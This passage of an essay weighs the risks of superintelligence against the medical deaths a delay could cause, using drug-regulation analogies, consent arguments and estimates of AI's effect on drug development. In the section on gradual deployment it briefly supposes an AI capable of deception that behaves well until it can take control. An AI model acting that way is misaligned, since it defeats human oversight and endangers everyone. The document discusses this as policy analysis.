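Bostrom does not think his models support any particular policy on their own. If he had to sum up their practical implications, he would say that developers should move quickly toward very capable AI and then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful countries. People who quote the 97% figure as his advice to accept a 97% risk mistake the first step of his analysis for its conclusion.

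### A delay is not a permanent ban

Few people who want to slow AI want to stop it forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. The launch-or-never test therefore tells us little about an ordinary slowdown, unless a temporary pause would turn into a permanent one. (Bostrom models temporary delays separately, and his answer there depends on how fast AI gets safer.)

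Some people do expect a pause to last. wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now could easily mean it is never built. In wolajacy's view, recent progress has depended on huge investment, and investors are easily frightened. Once the investment stopped, it would be hard to restart, and AI would advance only as fast as computer chips improve.

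Grace thinks a pause is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Her argument seems stronger. A collapse in investment could turn a one-year pause into a much longer one, but even on wolajacy's account chips would keep improving, which would make it cheaper to start again. The risk of a collapse is a reason to expect a pause to overrun and to count the extra years against it, but not much of a reason to treat every pause as a permanent ban.

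Barnett's version of the argument deals directly with delays, and it focuses on people alive today because he thinks nobody can predict how a policy will affect the world over billions of years. He adds that an AI that destroyed humanity might go on to build its own civilization, whereas an asteroid impact might leave the universe empty. He agrees that humanity's destruction by AI would still be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now.

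He also argues that an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be powerful enough to cure aging. That may be true, but it does not make the two outcomes equally likely, because curing aging requires the AI to do what people want, and it could kill everyone if it does not.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by only one. Simple arithmetic supports both judgments. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point reduction would save 800 million expected lives, while about 62 million people die from all causes in a year. A one-point reduction would save 80 million, while roughly 620 million people would die in ten years at the current rate (Barnett says nearly a billion). This comparison favors the case against delay, because it assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented every death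 in the world from the first day of the delay.

He opposes slowing AI because he thinks the chance of extinction is very low and delay would do little to reduce it. He argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. This assumes that early failures will be small enough to learn from.

In his two examples, Barnett accepts a delay that reduces the risk by ten percentage points a year and rejects one that reduces it by a tenth of a point a year. On the same generous assumption, the break-even point is a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points for each year of delay. Someone who agreed with Barnett about the value of every life could therefore still favor a slowdown if they thought a year of safety work would reduce the risk by a percentage point or two.

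## Who bears the risk of a mistake, and whether it can be undone

Barnett's break-even point and Bostrom's test both compare total lives lost and saved, without distinguishing people who chose a risk from people who had it imposed on them. The distinction matters little for most medicines, because the patients a drug might harm are also the ones it might help. But an AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the system that caused it.

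### Adding everyone else to the calculation

Peltzman's consumer surplus measures what drugs are worth to the people who buy them. It is a good measure of the benefit to society only if the buyers also bear the costs. Otherwise economists have to subtract the external risk, meaning the harm that may fall on people who neither use the product nor agreed to its use. The net benefit is then:

*benefit to users − harm to users − harm to everyone else*

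For a heart drug, the last term is close to zero. When practolol blinded patients, their neighbors could still see. For a superintelligent system, it could be the largest of the three. Here is a made-up example of each, in expected lives:

| | Heart drug | Superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Harm to users | 200 | 10 million |
| Harm to everyone else | 0 | 70 million |
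| Net benefit | 9,800 | −50 million |

The AI system in this example has one billion users and a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. It is expected to save 20 million more of its users than it kills, so they have good reason to want it, and a company could make a lot of money selling it to them. Consumer surplus would be large even though the product is expected to kill more people overall than it saves.

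The example assumes that only users benefit. If the system's cures reached everyone at the same rate, they would save 240 million lives, for a net gain of 160 million. So external risk does not prove that anyone should slow AI down, but it does make strong demand for AI poor evidence that the benefits exceed the risks. Strong demand for a heart drug is at least some evidence that the drug's benefits exceed its risks.

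Lawsuits also deter AI companies less than drug companies. Klein and Tabarrok argue that mistaken drug approvals get corrected partly because injured patients sue. An AI company that killed everyone would face no lawsuits, and one that risked doing so would owe nothing if the disaster did not happen.

Bostrom's calculation avoids the problem with consumer surplus because he treats everyone alive as the patient and counts the harm to all of them. The objections to his test concern consent, the difference between some people dying and everyone dying, and the people who would have lived later.

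### Medicines that endanger other people

Some medicines harm people who never took them. Thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol (DES) both did their worst damage to children in the womb. DES is a hormone that American doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. A controlled trial found in 1953 that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters. Peltzman's argument that doctors learn from experience is very weak in a case like this, because few doctors would connect a young woman's cancer with a pill her mother took twenty years earlier.

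The FDA sometimes allows drugs with such risks under strict conditions. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception unless they abstained from sex. Patients could not waive these rules by accepting the risk, because much of the risk was to someone else.

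With antibiotics, the external risk is resistance. Each course kills vulnerable bacteria and leaves resistant ones to spread, which makes the drug slightly less useful to everyone else. When the FDA approves an antibiotic for people, it mainly weighs the benefits and side effects for the patient, and leaves resistance largely to prescribing guidelines. It has been stricter about farm animals. In the mid-1990s it approved antibiotics called fluoroquinolones for poultry, and resistant *Campylobacter*, a frequent cause of food poisoning, then became more common in people. The agency moved to withdraw its approval in 2000, but one manufacturer, Bayer, fought the decision until 2005. Researchers were still finding resistant strains in chicken after that.

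Governments are stricter still about research on dangerous viruses, since an accident in one laboratory could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a review process. Before funding such work, officials now had to judge that its benefits justified its risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The FDA, by contrast, can approve a heart drug even if a safer one exists. The rule for virus research applied only to work the government funded, so privately funded work was exempt.

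The closest parallel to the AI dispute is probably xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people. The patient might gain years of life, but an animal virus could adapt to the patient's body and then spread to others. *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (Bach, Fishman and colleagues, 1998) called for a moratorium on all such transplants. Seachrist, who covered the debate for the news service BioWorld, reports that Bach and his colleagues called xenotransplantation the inverse of immunization, which protects the population but occasionally harms an individual. Fritz Bach, the lead author, wanted the public to have some way to consent to the risk to the population.

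US regulators did not go that far. In 1999 the FDA effectively ruled out trials with organs from monkeys and apes until researchers knew more about the infection risk. Federal guidelines in 2001 said recipients of any animal organ should accept lifelong monitoring and never give blood. In 2025 the agency cleared formal trials of kidneys from genetically modified pigs. Many patients died waiting for organs in the meantime, but caution about viruses probably caused few of those deaths, because for most of that time surgeons could not stop the body from rejecting a pig's organ.

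In all of these cases except ordinary antibiotics, regulators imposed extra precautions when a risk fell on other people, and they usually tried to allow the product or research under conditions. These precedents support special rules for dangerous AI more than they support a permanent ban.

### Opting out of AI and opting out of a pause

FDA approval allows doctors to prescribe a new heart drug, but a patient who distrusts it can still refuse it. An AI catastrophe would affect people whether or not they had agreed to the risk.

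The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies, Häggström points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. He acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but replies that far more lives are at stake too.

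Häggström does not think medicine's rule of informed consent can simply be extended to AI. If everyone had a veto, no project that affected many people could go ahead. Without a veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, individuals could not opt out, so it would be wrong to call the arrangement informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a later reply to Bostrom, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent.

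Bostrom answered a similar complaint from a reader of the forum version. He agreed that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, but said that one can analyze the risks of an operation without settling who should decide. That is a fair defense of his calculations, but it makes the surgery comparison less persuasive as a reason to go ahead. A surgeon who performs a high-risk operation normally has the patient's permission, and operating without it would be assault even if the odds were good.

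Opponents of a pause can reply that nobody could opt out of a pause either. A woman with incurable cancer might die because a slowdown delayed the cure, though she never agreed to wait, and her death would be as irreversible as any that AI might cause.

This reply restores part of the symmetry, because launching AI and pausing it would both bind people who object. A rule that required everyone's consent would forbid both, so consent alone cannot show that slowing AI is right. But a pause would leave the woman with a disease she already had, while a catastrophe would also kill healthy people who could have expected to live for decades. Voters can end a pause if they decide it was a mistake, though that would come too late for her. A legislature also has some democratic authority to impose a pause, whereas a company has none to risk the public's lives.

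The argument from democratic authority is limited, because no legislature represents the whole world. If the United States paused AI, patients in India might have to wait longer for a cure, but they would have no vote on that pause or on an American launch.

Bostrom suggests that a pause could also drag on without a collapse in investment, if people in power kept putting off the launch. If the decision-makers are never very old or very sick, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single government or international body controlled the timing. Even so, the people living under an overlong pause could still end it, whereas an extinction would be permanent.

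### A hundred drugs and one catastrophe

Suppose a regulator approves 100 drugs, each with an independent 5% chance of doing serious harm. On average five will be harmful, and at least one almost certainly will be, but the chance that more than ten are harmful is only about 1%. The regulator can withdraw the bad drugs, keep the good ones and improve its tests. After thalidomide, for example, regulators required better animal tests for birth defects.

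Suppose instead that a single AI launch has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Most likely nobody dies, but if the launch goes wrong, there is no one left to withdraw the system or learn from the mistake.

Some of this difference comes from scale, since no drug could kill eight billion people. To set scale aside, suppose the world consists of 100 isolated groups of 80 million people, and each group launches its own AI system with a 5% chance of killing everyone in that group and no one else. If they all launch at once, the expected death toll is 400 million, the same as for one global launch with a 5% chance of killing everyone. If they launch one at a time and stop after the first disaster, the expected toll falls to just under 80 million. Drug trials reduce harm in a similar way, by starting with a few dozen volunteers before moving to thousands.

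When the whole world is at risk, people have to rely much more on theory. Häggström describes how scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three physicists studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead in July 1945. The people in charge did not yet know, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. But they had equations for the relevant physics, and no one has comparable equations for the behavior of a superintelligent system.

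However, Bostrom notes that AI could arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, which would give people more chances to notice a problem. Barnett's hope that AI will become safer the way aircraft did depends on those chances. This hope is reasonable for ordinary failures, such as a medical chatbot that gives bad advice. It is less convincing for a system capable of deception, which might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control.

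Gradual releases also create a problem for anyone who sets a limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The risks of similar models are probably not independent, so this calculation illustrates a flaw in the rule and is not a forecast. The FDA can judge drugs one at a time because one bad drug does not end all the others.

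### What a recall can and cannot fix

Even short of catastrophe, an AI model can be harder to withdraw than a drug. Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* points out that once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and nobody can get all the copies back. Keeping the model on the company's own servers only partly solves this, because others can still train their own models on its answers. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese AI companies did this with its model Claude, using 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges. The article is right about copying, though it also promotes its author's own method of managing risk.

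Live vaccines pose a similar problem. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to other people. This often immunizes them too, but in rare cases the virus paralyzes someone. The United States had about eight such cases a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and in 2000 it switched entirely to an injected vaccine with no live virus.

A withdrawal went badly in 2016, when health authorities around the world removed one of the three virus types from the oral polio vaccine because it was causing most of the outbreaks started by the vaccine. That type was still circulating in some places, and children born after the change had little protection against it. It has since paralyzed more than 3,000 children.

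The polio case shows that withdrawing a product can fail to undo its effects. Yet health workers could respond to the new outbreaks with more vaccination, and scientists developed a version of the vaccine that is less likely to cause them. A published AI model that helps criminals might also be a permanent but manageable problem. Human extinction would not be manageable, because no one would be left to respond.

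### A 97% chance that everyone dies

Bostrom's launch-or-never test does not depend on whether people's deaths are correlated. He writes in a footnote that the risk in his models can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. One reader objected that this makes a 97% chance that everyone dies equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while a surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

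Bostrom replied that his test was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance. A lottery would also leave winners and losers with extremely unequal lives, which some people consider bad even if everyone had the same chance.

Deliberately killing people is morally different from taking a risk with their lives, so the horror of the lottery applies only partly to the gamble. But neither of Bostrom's reasons makes the gamble itself any better, and the objection does not depend on the extreme figure of 97%. The reader calculated that in one of Bostrom's models of a temporary delay, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, which is equivalent in expected deaths to killing about 2.6 billion people.

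The two deals are equal for people who care only about expected years of life among those now alive, but anyone who also wants humanity to continue has a reason to consider the gamble worse. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill every human. If he is right, part of the risk is of a disaster that some people would survive, which would be less bad than extinction.

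### The people who would have lived later

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Nothing in drug approval is comparable, although antibiotic resistance may harm people who are not yet born.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) reject the comparison between AI and a new drug, partly because a drug's side effects are limited to some people, while extinction is global and permanent. They want developers to proceed slowly until the risk is negligible, for example less than 0.001% per century.

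That standard is hard to justify if only people alive today count. A 0.001% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, less than half the number of people who die worldwide each day. If meeting the standard delayed superintelligence by many years, and superintelligence would have prevented even a small share of ordinary deaths, the delay would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

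Counting later generations changes this completely. Häggström cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then cost 8,000 expected lives among people alive now and 10 billion among people who would have come later. (Häggström is wary of taking such products of tiny probabilities and enormous numbers literally.)

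The same estimate can be added to Bostrom's launch-or-never test. Suppose each future person would live for 70 years, and that their number and quality of life would be the same with or without superintelligence. Their lives then come to 87.5 million years for each person alive today. If each of those years counts for a fraction *w* of a year of life now, the highest acceptable risk is 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + 87.5 million × *w*):

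| Weight of a future person's year (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1/10,000 | 13% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.0016% |

At equal weight, the limit is about as strict as the one Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. But even a weight of one-thousandth reduces the limit from 97% to 1.5%.

These limits assume that nothing else would wipe out humanity. If there were a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove it, the limit would not fall below about 10% however much weight we gave later generations. That could be a strong reason not to give up superintelligence forever, but it is a much weaker reason against a five-year delay, which would add only five years of exposure to those dangers.

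People disagree about how much later generations matter. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments make climate policy decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on their current citizens and may leave later ones worse off by running up debt. All of these points are compatible with giving later generations a small weight, which is enough to change the results in the table considerably.

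*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It disputes the common assumption among supporters of the argument from future generations that their argument is strictly utilitarian. The objection has some merit, because a utilitarian who counts all happiness equally would also have to count the happiness of any AI systems that replaced humanity. But nobody knows whether such systems would be happy or feel anything at all, and people can want humanity to survive without being utilitarians.

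Bostrom's models count only people alive today, though he said he would not argue that this is the correct view. Häggström accuses him of using this limitation to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Yet Häggström also considers bringing in later generations an impractical detour. He puts the current risk from AI at a double-digit percentage, and sees no need to argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone by 2030. This argument works against someone who expects only modest medical benefits from AI, but not against Bostrom, whose test can justify a double-digit risk even when only people alive now count.

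## How many deaths a delay in AI would cause

Barnett's break-even point assumed that AI would otherwise have prevented every death in the world from the first day of a delay. Nobody expects that, so a realistic estimate needs two more numbers. One is the share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent. The other is the pass-through, meaning the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatments reaching patients. The estimate is then:

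*deaths caused = days of delay × deaths per day × share prevented × pass-through*

### Three estimates for a delay of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, the figure Bostrom uses, so 10 to 15 million people die in that time. A delay of that length could not cause more deaths than this unless it overran. Here is that limit, with a middle and a low case:

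| | Share prevented | Pass-through | 60-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 100% | 100% | 10.2 million | 15.3 million |
| Middle case | 25% | 30% | 770,000 | 1.1 million |
| Low case | 5% | 10% | 51,000 | 77,000 |

The number of deaths per day is well established, but the share that AI would prevent and the extent to which a delay in AI would delay its medical benefits are guesses. According to a paper from OpenAI, cancer, heart disease and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74% of deaths worldwide. In the middle case, AI prevents a third of these, or about 25% of all deaths. In the low case, AI improves diagnosis and produces some good drugs but does little about aging.

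The share covers the deaths that AI medicine would eventually prevent, beyond those that medicine would have prevented without the delayed models. As in Gieringer's count, the delay makes each new treatment arrive somewhat later, so the extra deaths happen mostly in the years when those treatments would have come into use, and very few happen during the 60 to 90 days themselves.

The formula also treats all deaths alike, although medicine can only postpone them. Someone cured of leukemia at 20 may gain sixty years, while someone cured of pneumonia at 90 may die of a stroke within a year. Counting deaths would therefore greatly understate the value of a cure for aging.

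Estimates of deaths from drug lag were also uncertain, but the delayed drugs existed and researchers could debate their trial results. Most of the cures in the AI estimate have only been forecast, so two people who agree on all the current evidence could differ by a factor of ten on the share of deaths those cures would prevent.

Even a one-in-ten chance that AI medicine would prevent most deaths would add a lot to the expected death toll of a delay, so uncertainty about the benefits doesn't justify an estimate of zero.

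### How much of a delay reaches patients

A new drug must go through several stages, and AI speeds up some much more than others. The trial phases below are based on FDA figures collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory work | Researchers choose a target in the body, find a molecule that acts on it, and test it in cells and animals | About 4 years |
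| Phase I | 20 to 100 people take it, to check safety and dose | Several months |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years |
| Phase III | 300 to 3,000 patients take part in a larger test of benefits and harms | 1 to 4 years |
| FDA review | Officials judge the evidence | About a year or less |

OpenAI says trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, including the gaps between phases. The law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi put the whole path at 10 to 15 years in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. Subtracting the trial time from the middle of that range leaves roughly the four years for discovery. After approval, doctors still have to start prescribing the drug, which took over a decade for blood pressure pills.

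A delay in AI can do harm even though drug trials are slow. If researchers find a drug 90 days later and then test it for 7.5 years, patients still get it 90 days later. Slow trials reduce how much a delay in AI delays treatment only if something other than discovery is holding medicine back.

Research continues during a delay, which always reduces the pass-through somewhat. Suppose a new model would make medicine advance ten times as fast. If it arrives 90 days late, researchers will meanwhile have made 90 days of ordinary progress, which would have taken nine days with the model. The delay therefore sets medicine back 81 days, a pass-through of 90%. If the model would only double the speed of progress, the loss is 45 days, or 50%. In general, the pass-through is 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is how many times faster medicine would advance with the delayed model than with the tools researchers already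 have.

Trials matter because they limit *k*. Suppose medicine advances in rounds, with researchers using what they learn from testing one treatment to design the next. A round now takes about 12.5 years, and AI could shorten it in several ways:

| | Discovery | Trials | Review | Whole round | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 years | 7.5 years | 1 year | 12.5 years | |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1 | 8.9 | 29% |
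| Trials also take half as long | 0.4 | 3.75 | 1 | 5.2 | 59% |
| Trials take one year | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 81% |

The middle case uses about the first of these figures. The pass-through could be much lower if companies already have more promising molecules than they can afford to test, because finding molecules more effectively would then mostly add to the number waiting for trials. It could be higher if many new treatments do not depend on the results of earlier ones and there is money to test them all at once.

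The pass-through would also be higher if AI picked better candidates. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved. If AI raised that to three in ten, the same trials would yield three times as many medicines, and the pass-through would be about 67% even if no trial got any shorter.

### A century of progress in ten years

Amodei expects a much larger speed-up. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run experiments by directing people and laboratory robots. He predicts, as quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, that such AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when such AI exists rather than from the essay's publication.

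Amodei acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own pace, that good data are often scarce, and that studies in people can take years or decades. In notes on the essay, Lockwood shares Amodei's doubt that a century of progress could fit into a single year.

Amodei mainly argues that most medical progress comes from a few discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these arguably account for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many also came later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could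 make such discoveries ten times as often.

This argument is good for discoveries but weaker for treatments. Scientists turned CRISPR into an editing tool in 2012, but no regulator approved a treatment based on it until late 2023. Cleverer researchers might have saved most of the 25 years before 2012, but probably much less of the eleven years after.

Amodei has suggested that those later years could shrink too, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) replied that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

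Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's best example of a disease for which good predictions have not made trials short or cheap. Researchers have a rat model that predicts unusually well which drugs will work, and 84% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. But only two drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, which are fairly rare, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

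A reader of Asimov Press answered that an AI-designed miracle drug would not need such trials, because nobody would insist on fifteen years of study if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy after a few months. The statistics partly support this, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients.

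The reply is convincing for people who are already sick and would visibly recover, but much less so for drugs that prevent disease. If a pill is meant to stop healthy 50-year-olds from having strokes at 70, even a perfect one will show no benefit until people who did not take it start having strokes. A cure that works quickly could also have dangerous side effects that take years to appear, as practolol's did.

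Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as bone density that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. AI may help find more of these. But proving that a surrogate works requires long-term data from people, and getting bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. Teslo attributes the delay more to scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process than to a lack of scientific ability.

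If Amodei's forecast came true in full, the tenfold speed-up would give a pass-through of 90%. If we also guess that AI medicine would then prevent three-quarters of deaths, a delay of 60 to 90 days would cause about 7 to 10 million deaths. Someone who gives that forecast only a 10% chance, and thinks the delay would otherwise cause no deaths, should still expect 700,000 to 1 million deaths on average, close to the middle case. Supporters of a delay therefore need to do more than say that Amodei is probably wrong.

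### Whether shorter trials would save more lives

At a pass-through of 30%, a 90-day delay in AI would make treatments 27 days late, which is 1% of the 7.5 years that trials take on average. Under Amodei's forecast, treatments would be 81 days late, or about 3% of that time. Making trials a few percent faster could therefore save as many lives as a short delay in AI would lose, and it would also help patients waiting for drugs developed without AI.

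Such savings seem possible without weakening the evidence. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. In the United States, a company usually also has to apply to the FDA. Teslo reports that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, though this comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

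Shorter trials would also attract more research. Teslo cites a study in which private companies invested 112% more in blood cancers than in solid tumors, a difference the researchers linked to trial length. The FDA relied on quick surrogate endpoints for about 92% of its blood cancer approvals but only about half of its solid tumor approvals. The researchers estimated that bringing a therapy to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23%.

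Epstein and Niazi want the FDA to require human trials only when they would resolve a real uncertainty. Laboratory comparisons can show almost everything a trial would about a near copy of an existing biological drug, but no prediction can replace a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that acts on an untested target. This seems better than shortening all trials equally, which would risk approving another harmful drug like Vioxx.

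A delay in AI would still harm patients, since governments could reform trials and let AI proceed as well. Faster trials would also make each day of that delay matter more. If reform halved trial times with or without the new AI, a round would take 8.75 years without it and 5.15 years with discovery ten times faster, which would raise the pass-through from 29% to about 41%. But faster trials would probably help patients more than preventing a short pause in AI would.

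### What AI had done for patients by late 2026

The best evidence still comes from diagnosis. In the Swedish mammography trial, Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard method. That is a real improvement, but the software reads only one kind of image.

Reports conflict about whether any regulator has approved an AI-designed drug, partly because they cover different countries and partly because people disagree about what counts as AI-designed. AIAIAI.FYI found no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval as of October 2026. But China has conditionally approved a Covid-19 pill that Westlake University developed with the help of AI, as Liu (2026) reports in *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* ("China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved").

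The Westlake team screened a library of 49 billion compounds for ones that block an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself, which left more than 100 candidates. Making and testing them all would have been slow, so the team used an AI model to pick nine, and six of those blocked the enzyme strongly. According to Tide News' *西湖大学自主研发，国内首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (2026), the team settled on its molecule within six months. It then spent two years testing the molecule and trying to improve it, but found that the original was the best version.

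Discovery and trials together took three and a half years, which is very fast. But the team formed in March 2020, and news of the approval came in September 2026. If the three and a half years began when the team formed, the trials ended in late 2023 and approval took nearly three more years. AI helped find a molecule in six months, but patients waited about six years for it, and the emergency was over by then.

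In the United States, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the pill completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients in 16 weeks, against 14% for a rival drug, and that an FDA decision is due in mid-March 2027. It is doubtful whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers, starting in about 2016, relied heavily on physics-based simulation, with some machine learning. It would also prevent few deaths, because psoriasis is rarely fatal.

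Rentosertib matters more for that purpose. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine designed it with generative AI and gave it to the first patient in a Phase III trial in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). In an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 mL. Nobody will know whether that result can be repeated until the Phase III trial, which will include 320 patients, has results.

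Many other AI-enabled treatments are at earlier stages than these two. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only 8 had got further. Some have disappointed. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes a drug from the company Recursion that proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little sign of working.

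Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold, is at an earlier stage despite having some of the best technology. In February 2026 it announced that its software was more than twice as accurate as the latest AlphaFold on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins. In November it raised another $5 billion and reported positive laboratory results, but it was still preparing for its first human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds* had reported a target of late 2026 for those trials.

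Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, offers an explanation for this pattern. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review he co-wrote, calls the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". It models the whole process and finds that raising the success rate, especially in Phase II, would help most. Yet AI developers have concentrated on finding molecules, where data are plentiful and laboratory tests give quick answers. Researchers already know of more than a million molecules with some biological activity, but only thousands of drugs are on sale.

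Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, conclude that people who say a slowdown would delay lifesaving medicines are offering rhetoric without results. That is a fair description of AI's record so far but a weaker prediction, because the drugs now in late trials come from the AI of several years ago, and even a perfect molecule designed by today's models would still be years from approval. The lack of approved drugs is therefore weak evidence of what the next models could do. Amodei also conceded in November 2026 that "all we have are early results" and that trials would still take time, though he expected AI to speed them up a lot (quoted in Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*, 2026).

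### Slowing general models without slowing medicine

The toll would be much smaller if governments could slow the most powerful general models without slowing medical AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this approach in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They say that gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI can advance without superintelligence, and that sick people would have a better chance that way because superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody has ever been revived this way, so it would be unwise to lower the estimated death toll because of it.

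The record so far supports them on narrow AI. The mammography software, the Westlake model and Isomorphic's design engine are all specialized systems, and a limit on frontier models need not affect any of the three.

Barnett objected that narrow tools will achieve much less than general agents, and Amodei's picture of AI is a reason to take that objection seriously. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that chooses the questions, designs the experiments and invents new methods. He says people most often misunderstand his view by thinking of AI as just a tool for analyzing data. Scientists already use general models in this work. Amodei says researchers who design drugs, study cancer genetics or run trials are finishing tasks with Claude in a fraction of the time they used to take.

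Narrow tools may also not be enough to help researchers choose the right drug targets. Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI has become good at making molecules to fit a given target, but that researchers often choose the wrong target because they do not understand the disease. Shaywitz reports Koller's finding that about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets. Choosing better targets means combining evidence from genetics, cell biology and patients, which seems to require a general scientist.

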